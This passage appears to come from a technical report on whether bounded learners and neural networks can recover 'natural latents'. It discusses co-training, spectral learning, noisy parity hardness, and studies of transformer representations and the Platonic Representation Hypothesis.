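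Locality makes the search much smaller. If the 1,000 variables are sensors in a row and each chunk must be an unbroken stretch, there are about 42 billion pairs of chunks, few enough for a computer to list. But each pair still has to be tested, and the table for two stretches of 40 yes-or-no sensors again has 2^80 cells.

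## Learning a summary from a finite sample

An agent that has a sample instead of the full distribution can fail because it has too little data, as with the million-sided die, or too little computing time. In the second case, the sample contains everything the agent needs, but no known method can extract the summary in a reasonable time, and gathering more observations may not help. Learning theorists measure the two requirements separately, as sample complexity (the number of observations a task needs) and computational complexity (the number of steps).

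### A shared bit with faint traces

In an example constructed for this report, a fair coin lands on +1 or −1. Two instruments take 100 readings each, and every reading is also +1 or −1. Each reading matches the coin 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so its correlation with the coin is 0.2. The coin is a good natural latent over the two sets of readings. It mediates exactly between them, and either set alone leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

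The learner doesn't know that a coin exists. It has a sample of paired records, and it takes three steps:

1. It pairs each reading from one instrument with each reading from the other, which gives 10,000 pairs, and averages the product of each pair over the sample.
2. It applies the singular value decomposition from Wentworth's linear experiment to this table, which yields a weighted sum of each instrument's readings.
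3. It takes the sign of either sum as its summary.

The true average of each product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With 1,000 samples, chance typically shifts each average by about 0.03, so no single entry in the table is reliable. But all 10,000 entries have the same true average, and together they form a pattern whose strength, measured by the largest singular value, is 100 × 0.04 = 4. With m samples, chance alone produces patterns with a strength of about 2√(100/m). For 1,000 samples this is 0.63, so the real pattern stands out clearly. For 25 samples it is about 4, as strong as the real pattern, and the learner would need more data.

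The weights are nearly equal, so the learner in effect adds up the 100 readings. The total is typically about 20 in the direction of the coin's outcome, give or take 10, and its sign is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. The calculation takes around ten million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The learner can't tell which outcome people call heads, but one labelled example will probably show it which.

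### Two views of one hidden label

Learning theorists studied pairs of chunks like these, which they call two views of a hidden label, long before anyone defined natural latents. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) used the example of a web page, which a program can classify either by the words on the page or by the words in the links that point to it. They assumed that each view alone determines the label and, for their main theorem, that the views are independent given the label. These assumptions are the exact forms of redundancy and mediation, so the label is an exact natural latent.

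They began with views that have few possible values. Their learner applies the component method to its sample instead of the full table. Suppose each view has 1,000 possible values, half positive and half negative, and all 500,000 permitted pairs are equally likely. About 12,000 random pairs will, 99 times in 100, join all the positive values into one component and all the negative values into another. One labelled example from each component is then enough to label everything. A learner that had only one view and memorised labels would need on the order of 1,000 labelled examples.

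Longer views make this approach hopeless. A 40-bit view has about a trillion possible values, and the learner would need tens of trillions of pairs. To learn from fewer, it must assume that the rule connecting a view to its label belongs to some limited class. Blum and Mitchell proved that unlabelled pairs are then enough, if three conditions hold:

- The views are independent given the label.
- A fast method exists for learning rules in this class from examples with some random errors in their labels.
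- The learner starts with a clue in one view that predicts the label slightly better than chance.

The learner uses the clue as a faulty label for the other view. Suppose half of all pages are course pages, and the word "handouts" appears on 24 per cent of course pages and 16 per cent of others. If the learner labels pages by this word alone, it gets 76 per cent of course pages and 16 per cent of others wrong. Because the views are independent given the true label, these errors are random with respect to the words in the links. The two error rates add up to less than 100 per cent, so a method that tolerates random errors can recover the true rule.

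Such a weak clue is enough because independence leaves the learner few rules to choose from. If the learner knew the distribution, only four rules would always give the two views the same label: the true rule, its opposite, and the two rules that label every page the same way. This resembles Wentworth's account of how children learn words from a few examples. But Blum and Mitchell also noted that the strength of their theorem makes full independence less plausible in practice.

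They tested the idea on 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments, starting with only 12 labelled pages. One program used the pages and another used the links, and each labelled new examples for both to learn from. The combined error rate of the two programs fell from 11.1 per cent to 5.0 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for always guessing "not a course page". These figures are averages over five random splits of one small dataset, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

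### Counting pairs and triples

Spectral methods work like the coin example and, unlike co-training, don't need a clue to start from. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) applies one to systems that move between hidden states and produce an observation at each step. Each observation depends only on the current state, which mediates between the past and the future.

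Their algorithm counts how often single observations, pairs and triples occur at the start of many sequences. A singular value decomposition of the table of pairs finds as many directions as there are hidden states. The algorithm then uses the triples to work out how each new observation should move the learner's estimate along these directions. This estimate is a linear recoding of the true probabilities of the hidden states, so the learner gets the summary itself as well as good predictions.

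The guarantee requires that no hidden state produce the same mix of observations as some combination of the others, and that the transitions between states meet a similar condition. The number of samples needed grows as a system gets closer to breaking these conditions. Halving the smallest relevant singular value of the pair table can increase the bound on sample size sixteenfold. The number of distinct observations doesn't appear in the bound directly, which helps with data such as text, where every word in the vocabulary is a possible observation.

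Hsu and colleagues don't require redundancy. A single observation can leave the learner quite unsure of the state, as long as different states produce clearly different observations on average.

Pairwise tables can't always identify the hidden model completely. For example, if two sensors each respond to a hidden fair coin and have a covariance of 0.06, their correlations with the coin could be 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.6. If a third such sensor has a covariance of 0.10 with the first and 0.15 with the second, the square of the first sensor's correlation with the coin must be 0.06 × 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.04, so that correlation is 0.2.

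*A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade, 2012) gives a much more general version of this argument. In the simplest case, each document has one hidden topic and at least three words. The frequencies of word pairs narrow down the possible topics, and the frequencies of triples identify each topic's word distribution. This works if every topic occurs and no topic's word distribution is a mixture of the others'. The number of samples and steps needed then grows only as a fixed power of the number of topics.

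The extra views greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Without them or some other assumption, the number of samples needed to learn a general mixture of bell curves grows exponentially with the number of components.

The same approach extends to more complicated models, including ones in which each document mixes several topics. It splits a three-way table of numbers, called a tensor, into simple parts. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012) point out in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* that this is intractable for tensors in general, but feasible for the specially structured ones these models produce. Wentworth similarly hopes that natural abstractions have structure that makes them feasible to find, even if the general problem is intractable.

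### Predicting one view from the other

Modern machine learning systems usually find structure through self-supervised learning instead. A system first trains on a task that its designers make from the data itself, such as filling in a missing word or recognising two halves of the same document. It can then learn another task from relatively few labelled examples.

*Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that predict one view from the other. If the label mediates between the views, the best prediction of the second view is a mix of its averages under each label, weighted by the probability of that label given the first view. In the coin example, the best prediction for each of the 100 readings on the second instrument is 0.2 times the learner's estimate of the coin (on a scale from −1 to +1), so all the predictions depend on that single number.

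In general, the learner can recover the label's probabilities with a linear formula, as long as no label's average view is a combination of the other labels' averages. The number of labelled examples it needs then grows with the number of labels, however complicated the relationship between the first view and the label. Some error remains if mediation is only approximate or the predictions are imperfect, and it is larger when the label has a faint effect on the average view.

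Another method is contrastive learning, which trains a system to tell real pairs of views from mismatched ones. An ideal system would score each pair by how many times more often its two views occur together than they would by chance. In *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020) summarize a new first view by scoring it against a fixed set of randomly chosen second views. The list of scores is the learner's representation of the new view.

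The guarantee requires each view alone to predict the label nearly as well as both views together. This is close to the stochastic version of redundancy, but it measures error as the average squared difference between predictions instead of in bits. If that difference is 0.01 for each view, a linear formula based on the scores can come within about 0.04 of the best possible prediction, plus a term that shrinks as the list of scores gets longer. The main result doesn't need mediation. Training never uses the label, so the same scores work for any label that can be predicted well from either view alone.

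A related result by Lee and colleagues comes closest to the natural latent conditions. It concerns a method that fits a function of each view so that the two functions agree as closely as possible. If each view nearly determines the label, the resulting summary predicts the label well, provided the views don't share some other quantity almost as strongly.

All of these guarantees depend on how well the learner has solved its training task. Tosh and colleagues bound the error caused by an imperfect solution, but not the number of training steps needed to reach a good one.

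### A shared bit with no simple trace

The next example, also constructed, shows how large that number of steps can be. Each view is now a string of 1,000 bits, and someone secretly picks about half the positions in each string. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. In every sample, the two strings are random except that the bits at the secret positions have the same parity in both.

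This parity is an exact natural latent, because either string determines it and the strings are independent once it is known. Unlike the bit in two sealed envelopes, it is also easy to read for anyone who knows the secret positions, since they only have to count the 1s there. The learner's difficulty is finding those positions.

Simple statistics don't help, because if an observer leaves out even one secret position from either string, the remaining bits look exactly like independent fair coin flips. The 1,000 × 1,000 table of averages that worked for the two instruments therefore contains only chance variation, however many samples the learner collects.

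Algebra does help, because the secret positions of the two strings together contain an even number of 1s in every sample. Each sample therefore gives one equation with 2,000 yes-or-no unknowns, one for each position. A few more than 2,000 samples are enough to determine the unknowns. A computer can solve the equations in seconds with ordinary elimination, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

This method fails if there is a little noise, for example if the two parities disagree in 5 per cent of the samples. The parity of the first string is still an approximate natural latent, with a redundancy error of about 0.29 bits, compared with 0.71 for an empty summary. 10,000 samples are also still enough to identify the right set of positions, because it satisfies about 95 per cent of the equations and almost certainly no other set satisfies more than about 76 per cent. But an exhaustive search for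 it would have to check 2^2000 sets.

Elimination fails because a single false equation can spoil the answer. The learner could try random batches of 2,000 samples until one is clean, but the probability that a given batch is clean is 0.95^2000, or about 3 × 10^-45. At a billion batches a second, finding a clean one would take about 10^28 years on average.

The task is a version of a well-known problem, learning parity with noise. In its standard form, the learner sees random strings, each with the parity of some unknown set of positions, and a fraction of the reported parities are wrong. Adding the reported parity to the end of each 1,999-bit string and cutting the result in half gives the two views, so a fast method for the two views would solve the standard problem. Nobody has found a fast method for the standard problem despite decades of effort, and some encryption schemes rely on its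 difficulty, but nobody has proved that it is hard.

The guarantees from the easier cases all remain true, but they don't help with these strings:

| Result | Why it doesn't help |
|---|---|
| Co-training (Blum and Mitchell) | No known fast method learns parities from faulty labels, and the learner has no simple clue to start from |
| Spectral learning (Hsu and colleagues) | Tables of bits show no pattern, and a table of whole strings would need 2^1000 rows |
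| Predicting the other view (Lee and colleagues) | The average string is the same for both parities, so the best prediction for every bit is always one half |
| Matching pairs (Tosh and colleagues) | The guarantee applies, but solving the training task requires finding the secret positions |

The two forms of self-supervised learning fail for different reasons. A system that predicts each bit of the second string separately would learn nothing about the parity, even with unlimited data and computing time. An ideal system that matches pairs would learn the parity perfectly, and the only obstacle is the resources needed to train it. It would give two strings a score of 1.9 if their parities agree and 0.1 if they don't, so comparing a new string with one other string would be enough to sort it into the right group.

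### Hard cases with ordinary structure

Quite ordinary models can contain secret parities. In 1994, Michael Kearns and colleagues studied simple machines that move at random between states and print a symbol at each step. They showed that if learning parity with noise is hard, no fast method can learn to calculate the probabilities of the strings that such machines print. Such a machine can keep a running parity in its state, flip it whenever it prints a 1 in a secret position, and print the final parity, with occasional errors, at the end.

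Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch showed that learning hidden Markov models, the kind of system that the spectral algorithm learns, is in general at least as hard as learning parity with noise. They also gave a fast method for models in which the probabilities of moving between states satisfy a condition like the one in the spectral guarantee. Hsu and colleagues argue that the known hard cases look unlike anything people are likely to meet in practice. That is plausible for speech or text, although a hidden pattern would again look like noise.

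Guy Bresler, Frederic Koehler and Ankur Moitra studied restricted Boltzmann machines, in which observed variables interact only with hidden ones, and only in pairs. If each variable interacts with only a few others and every interaction pushes the variables towards agreement, a fast method can learn the distribution of the observed variables. If some interactions push the other way, the problem can be as hard as finding a small noisy parity, even with only a few hidden variables. The hidden variables can combine pairwise influences into patterns that involve many observed variables at once. So although objects in our world affect only their neighbours, what they share may not show up in simple statistics.

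### What separates the easy cases from the hard ones

The coin and the parity are each one bit, and both nearly satisfy the natural latent conditions. They differ in how many variables a learner has to look at together to see any effect of the shared bit. The coin affects the average product of two readings, but the parity affects only averages that involve all of the roughly 1,000 secret positions. A bounded agent therefore also needs shared information to show up in simple statistics, strongly enough to stand out from chance.

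If the secret sets had only two positions in each string, a learner could test every combination of two positions from one string and two from the other. A computer can test all of these roughly 250 billion combinations, and 100 samples would usually be enough to identify the right one. With three positions in each string, there are about 3 × 10^16 combinations, and with ten there are about 7 × 10^46. The computing time grows enormously as the sets get larger, while the amount of data needed grows only slowly.

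What counts as simple also depends on which features the learner starts with. Molecules in a gas move left as often as right at any temperature, so the velocities of molecules in two distant regions don't covary. Their squared velocities do covary if the temperature varies from one occasion to the next, because both regions are hot or cold together. A learner that only multiplies raw velocities will therefore miss the temperature, which is easy to find if it squares them first. Learning physical quantities like temperature takes at most a small change of features. Wentworth conjectures that natural abstractions relate distant parts of the world through sums of local features. If he is right and the features are simple, many natural abstractions would be easy to learn. That is a reason to test the conjecture on real systems, since the theorems about natural latents don't imply it.

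These results also bear on Kosoy's demand for a proof that abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, makes learning easier. The spectral results rely largely on mediation, in which a hidden state explains all the links between observations. Redundancy matters less there, because the algorithm works even when observations reveal the state only faintly. Redundancy also isn't enough to make learning easy, since the noise-free parity is perfectly redundant, but no known method can feasibly learn it once 5 per cent noise is added. Redundancy may help mainly after learning, when an agent that has found the summary can read it from whichever chunk is available.

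Bounded learners could still converge in a world that contains both kinds of shared information. If each of the two instruments also printed one of the 1,000-bit strings, the natural latent over their outputs would consist of the coin and the parity. Two learners with ordinary computers and plenty of samples would both find the coin and treat the strings as noise. They could translate each other's summaries, but both summaries would omit the parity. This would leave about 0.7 bits of mutual information between the instruments unexplained, and neither learner could feasibly run a test that would detect it.

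## What neural networks trained by gradient descent recover

Researchers can measure everything inside a neural network, so networks offer the most direct way to check which summaries a real learner acquires. As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. Studies of activations report three different kinds of finding, and people often treat one as if it implied the others:

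- Decoding: a simple formula recovers the summary from the activations.
- Use: the network relies on the summary, so altering it inside the network alters the outputs to match.
- Sharing: separately trained networks have the same summary.

A simple formula may recover a summary from a network's activations, the network may use that summary, and two networks may have similar activations. Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a network reads 500 rolls of a biased die and reports whether the first roll was a six. Its early layers may carry a copy of all 500 rolls, and a formula that averages them will recover the die's bias, though the network never uses it. Two networks that process the same photographs may have similar activations only because both encode each photograph's brightness. And a network can rely on a summary that no simple formula recovers, as in Wentworth's example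 of a system that encrypts everything inside it.

### What gradient descent learns in stages

Gradient descent improves a network through many small adjustments, so it works well only when small adjustments help. They hardly help a network learn a parity. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits and the correct output is the parity of the bits in three secret positions. A network that uses only one or two of those bits makes as many errors as one that ignores all three.

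Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on problems like this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). The networks learned, but the number of training steps they needed grew very quickly with the number of secret positions, much as the number of possible sets does. A string of 100 bits has 161,700 sets of three positions and about 1.2 billion sets of six. For most of training, the errors stayed at the level of guessing, and then they fell sharply. Throughout that time, the adjustments slightly favoured the secret positions, and the network's weights on them grew long before the errors changed.

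A network can learn the parity of several bits more easily when the correct output also includes parities of fewer of those bits. If each bit is +1 or −1, the parity of several bits is their product. Suppose the correct output is x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. The output is correlated with x1 by itself, so the network learns x1 early. Once its units respond to x1, a small adjustment towards x2 also reduces the errors, and after that one towards x3 does too. Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors call this structure a staircase. They measure a function's difficulty by its leap complexity, the largest number of new bits that the network has to learn at once. The leap is one for the staircase, two for x1 + x1x2x3, and three for x1x2x3 alone.

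In 2023 Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz conjectured that the number of training steps grows roughly as the length of the string raised to the power of the leap, or as the square of the length if the leap is one. For 100 bits, that would be roughly 10,000 steps for the staircase, a million for a lone parity of three bits, and 10^20 for a lone parity of ten. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks, under restrictive assumptions about the training.

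So a network may be able to learn a natural latent from some data but not from others, depending on what else the data contain. In the earlier example of learning from samples, two 1,000-bit strings share only a secret parity, and finding it requires a leap of about 1,000 bits. Ordinary training would make no progress even without noise, although algebra succeeds in that case. Real images and text aren't random bits, and the theory doesn't establish how long their leaps are.

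### Reading beliefs out of a transformer

The clearest evidence that training can produce a known summary comes from data whose hidden structure the experimenters chose. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to predict the next symbol generated by a hidden Markov model. Someone who knows how such a model works still has to infer which hidden state it is in. Her belief state is the probability she gives each hidden state after reading the symbols so far.

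One of their illustrations is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. A reader who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of one third. If she reads a 1, it was the fixed 1 with probability two thirds and the random bit otherwise. If she then reads another 1, the first 1 must have been the fixed one, so she knows that a 0 comes next. If she then reads a 0 instead, she thinks the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as she did at the start, but her belief state is different. A network that kept only its odds for the next symbol would not distinguish these two belief states.

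Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal belief state for every possible input and fitted a linear formula to predict it from a transformer's activations. For a process with three hidden states and three symbols, the belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The formula reproduced this fractal from the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer. It also worked on the 80 per cent of inputs left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

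A second experiment used a process that prints two random bits and then their parity. No two symbols are correlated, and many different belief states give the same odds for the next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the network fit the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but fit the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. So the network kept distinctions that it would need only to predict later symbols. The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to recover the full pattern, because no single layer contained it.

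This parity process has a natural latent, the machine's hidden state, though Shai and colleagues didn't discuss it in those terms. The two chunks are a long stretch of symbols before some point and a long stretch after it. Either stretch is enough to work out where each group of three begins, because under a wrong grouping the parities soon fail to match. Either also determines any bit that carries over. For example, if the cut falls between the two random bits, the earlier stretch contains the first bit, and the later one gives it as the parity of its first two symbols. Each stretch therefore determines the hidden state, which has five possible values and carries about 2.25 bits. Given that state, the two stretches are independent.

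In the process with the fractal, the ideal belief is not a natural latent. It mediates between past and future, but it fails redundancy because the future alone doesn't reveal it. The belief can take infinitely many values, while the past and future share at most about 1.6 bits because the hidden state has only three values. The network trained on this process learned a mediator, which good prediction requires, and the experiment gives no sign that redundancy played any part.

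Shai and colleagues decoded the beliefs but did not test whether the transformers use them to update on new symbols. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas language models have vocabularies of over 50,000. They point out that for realistic data the beliefs would have more dimensions than the network can hold, so it would have to compress them. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the parity task without representing the beliefs linearly. Gradient descent therefore arrived at a linear representation because of how training works, not because the task requires one.

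*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) builds on this result. It reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, and interprets attention in transformers as moving information around the space of beliefs. It overstates the 2024 work by describing it as showing that transformers which minimise their prediction error must represent the whole future. Shai and colleagues had a theorem for recurrent networks, but only a hypothesis supported by experiments for transformers.

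### Accurate orbits, strange forces

A network may contain a summary that it can't apply to anything new. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position from only the earlier positions of the sun and planets, taken one week or six months apart. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had never seen.

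The researchers then trained the network a little further on 100 small new tasks and examined how it generalised. The right answer in each task was a simple function of a planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine its future in Newton's mechanics. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

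They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on data from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions of the force's strength. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19 · m1)), and three of the five didn't involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that they had given the true state.

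The comparison model had an advantage, though. A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same track even though the force on the heavy one is greater. The sun's wobble could reveal the planet's mass in principle, but the network received positions rounded to about 0.014 of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter moves the real Sun by only about 0.005 of that distance. So even someone who applied Newton's laws perfectly but saw only the tracks would often misjudge the strength of the force in a new solar system. Their forces would still weaken with the square of the distance, however, while the network's did not.

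Let the chunks be an early and a late stretch of one planet's track. Either stretch, if long enough, determines the size, shape and direction of the ellipse and the timing of the orbit, and therefore the mass of the sun. Given those, neither stretch gives any more information about the other. Kepler's description of the orbit is therefore a natural latent, apart from rounding. So is a Newtonian list of the planet's position and velocity at a chosen moment together with the sun's mass, because each description can be calculated from the other. Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness theorem treats the two as the same variable. A network could represent this latent in something like Kepler's form and still do badly on tasks that are simple only in Newton's form.

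Another of the study's tasks is easier to interpret. A marker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and can't step off either end. The network sees only the moves. The marker's position at any moment is a natural latent over the moves before and after it, provided that both stretches are long. The earlier moves determine the position because they can be tracked from the start. The later moves determine it once they have taken the marker to both ends, because only one position at that moment is then consistent with them.

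After training, every network's top prediction was a legal move every time. The researchers then gave each network small sets of examples in which every position had a random label, 0 or 1. They tested whether the network gave the same label to histories that end at the same position, and whether it gave different labels to histories that end at different positions. They repeated this with the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The LSTM is an older, recurrent design.

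| Task | Network | Same state, same label | Different state, different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of five positions | LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Line of five positions | LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Line of five positions | Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line of five positions | Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
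| Othello | Transformer, trained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On the line, the LSTM came fairly close to treating the position as what matters. The transformer was far from doing so, even though a natural latent existed and the model had learned to make only legal moves. On Othello, training on moves did not improve either of the transformer's scores. The Othello board may not be a natural latent, because later moves show which squares were empty but reveal the colours of the pieces only indirectly.

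Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks merge states in which the same moves are legal. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same three moves, so a network could treat them alike and still never predict an illegal move. Their measurements fit this idea for every network they tested. When they trained a network to draw the Othello board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves.

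This seems to conflict with the result for the parity process, where the transformer kept belief states apart even when they implied the same probabilities for the next symbol. But Shai and colleagues found those distinctions by combining all the layers, and the final layer did not represent them well. Further training may build mostly on information that is easy to read from the last layers. If so, a formula can decode a summary from a network even when the network does not use that summary on a new task.

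### The same skull twice

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but differ internally. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns a colour, so its complete behaviour is a single picture, in this case a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose parents for the next generation. The researchers gave a network with the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to match the skull point by point, and the two pictures look identical.

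Every unit in such a network also computes a picture, so the researchers could see how each network builds its skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units handle the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing a single weight can change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the pictures are a patchwork for 12 layers and become symmetrical only at the output. Changing any of its weights distorts the skull in a meaningless way. The researchers also examined other combinations of units, in case they had been looking at the wrong ones, and found the same disorder.

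They present this as a warning about large models, but stress that skulls are a toy problem and that gradient descent need not always produce such disorder. They suspect that any method aimed at a single fixed target tends to produce it. The comparison also favours the bred network in one respect, because people had selected it over many generations for being interesting to vary, while nothing in the trained network's task rewarded reuse. The evidence from language models is thinner. In one example, GPT-3, a 2020 model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such signs fade in larger models, but argue that the disorder might persist unseen.

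The probabilistic theory of natural latents does not apply to this experiment, because the picture is fixed and there is no uncertainty for a latent to explain. The version based on program length does apply. Either half of the skull nearly determines the other, so the pattern of one half is a natural latent over the two. The trained network reproduced both halves without storing that pattern once and using it twice. Training would favor reuse more strongly if the network had to draw thousands of different symmetrical faces.

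### How alike are separately trained networks?

Most of the evidence that different networks share representations comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite it as part of their evidence for convergence.

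To test the hypothesis, researchers feed captions to language models and the matching images to vision models, then compare how the two networks' representations arrange the items. If the hypothesis holds, an image and its caption should have similar places in the two arrangements. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in the other. A local measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. In Huh and colleagues' study, this overlap reached about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. They left open whether that was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

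Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks score higher on many such measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width. If two networks described each of 1,024 items with 8,192 random numbers, every item would resemble itself far more than any other item in both networks. That pattern alone would make their similarity tables alike enough for a CKA score of about 0.89 out of 1, even though the numbers were unrelated. The neighbour measure hardly has this problem, because chance produces an overlap of about 1 per cent at any width.

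Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 chance scores will be higher than a typical one.

Their correction shuffles which caption goes with which image, repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and records the scores that arise by chance. A real score counts only to the extent that it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure, and stayed near 0.85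 for the neighbour measure.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another, but not on how close they are. A correlation of 0.45 is still some trend, so the evidence for global convergence is weaker but not gone. Gröger and colleagues also warn that similarity scores have no natural scale, so the test can show that two networks are more similar than expected by chance, but not that they have converged.

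You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counts the links that the two trees share. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also generally rose with the models' capability. When the shared links also had to match in length, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

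Their global measure partly reflects local structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and at least 512 of the 1,023 links joining 1,024 items are of this kind. Two networks that agreed only about close neighbours would therefore share many links.

The distance test is also very strict at some settings. At the tolerant setting, a shared link keeps half its weight if it is twice as long in one network as in the other. At the moderate setting, a 10 per cent mismatch leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the weight, and the strictest setting is a hundred times more demanding. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to pass at either of these stricter settings. You and colleagues therefore have good evidence that networks increasingly agree on which items belong together, but their results at the stricter settings are little help in judging whether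 the distances roughly agree.

Nobody designed these comparisons to find natural latents, and no natural latent is known for the images and captions. Similarity scores can also miss a summary that two networks share. Suppose each network stores the temperature of a gas along with nine other quantities on the same scale, and one network's nine are different from and unrelated to the other's. Those other quantities mostly determine which items are neighbours, so the overlap between the two networks' neighbours will be low.

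### Wentworth's own comparisons

Wentworth has tried to compare networks in a way closer to his theory, as a first step towards his pragmascope. He took two networks with different designs that had both learned a set of handwritten digits without errors, and tested whether a change to the training data that shifts the most sensitive settings of one also shifts those of the other. If it does, the two have probably picked up the same feature of the data.

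In practice, the main problem with the plan was that a handful of digits that were hard for the network dominated the results. Readers had raised two other concerns. One pointed out that two networks that make no errors have nearly the same outputs, so they might respond alike for that reason alone. Another predicted that the changes to the data would exploit accidents. If all the images have a white background, for example, one network might rely on an arbitrary mix of white pixels and a second network on a different mix.

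He then turned to a simple network that generates images from a short list of numbers. He calculated how the image changes when each number changes slightly, and used singular value decomposition to find the combinations of numbers that affect the image most. He again aimed to translate features from one network to another trained on the same data. He said that this worked "a lot better" but revealed little about the networks' internals. The method compares the images that the networks produce, and two networks that have learned to produce the same images should agree on how those images vary. He described the work as rough heuristic testing, without predictions carefully derived from the theory.

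### Other reasons for networks to be alike

Wentworth and Lorell also cite the success of merging tuned models. But models tuned from a common base start with the same internal representations, and light tuning may leave most of them in place. If so, successful merging shows that tuning changes little, not that independently trained models learn the same representations.

Comparisons between vision and language models are better evidence because the networks process different kinds of data, but the networks still aren't fully independent. Gröger and colleagues tested five families of vision model. CLIP and its tuned variant learned by matching images to captions, and the ImageNet models learned from categories that people had named. Only MAE and DINOv2 learned from images without any words. It would help to know whether the trend is as strong for those two families as for the others.

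People also took the photographs and wrote the text that networks are trained on. One critic argues that networks converge on the human-scale world as people record it, and that adding satellite images and medical scans would only widen that record, because people built the instruments and chose what to measure. This weakens the claim that an alien mind would have the same concepts. It is less of a problem for Wentworth's hope that AI systems will share human concepts, since systems trained on human records seem more likely to do so.

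Networks trained on the same data can also agree because of accidents in that data. Suppose that all the horse photographs in a collection come from one archive, which prints its name in a corner of each. The name then appears in exactly the photographs that show horses, so "horse with a caption" is a natural latent over different parts of the images. Two networks trained on the collection would probably agree about it, and both would fail on a photograph of a horse without the caption. The regularity they found is real, but it holds only in the dataset.

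Neural networks' representations may also look alike partly because gradient descent should make them all miss patterns that can't be learned in small steps. A learner that used algebra might divide the same data differently.

Some features may appear across networks because they are the best solution to a common problem. Many vision networks with different designs and training sets learn edge detectors, but an efficient way to encode small patches of an image will involve edges almost regardless of what the image shows. Shared edge detectors are therefore weak evidence that networks also share features for dogs or trees. Researchers also recognise edge detectors easily, and are more likely to report them than a unit like the one in a well-studied vision network that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. An estimate of how much networks have in common will be too high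 if it leaves out such units.
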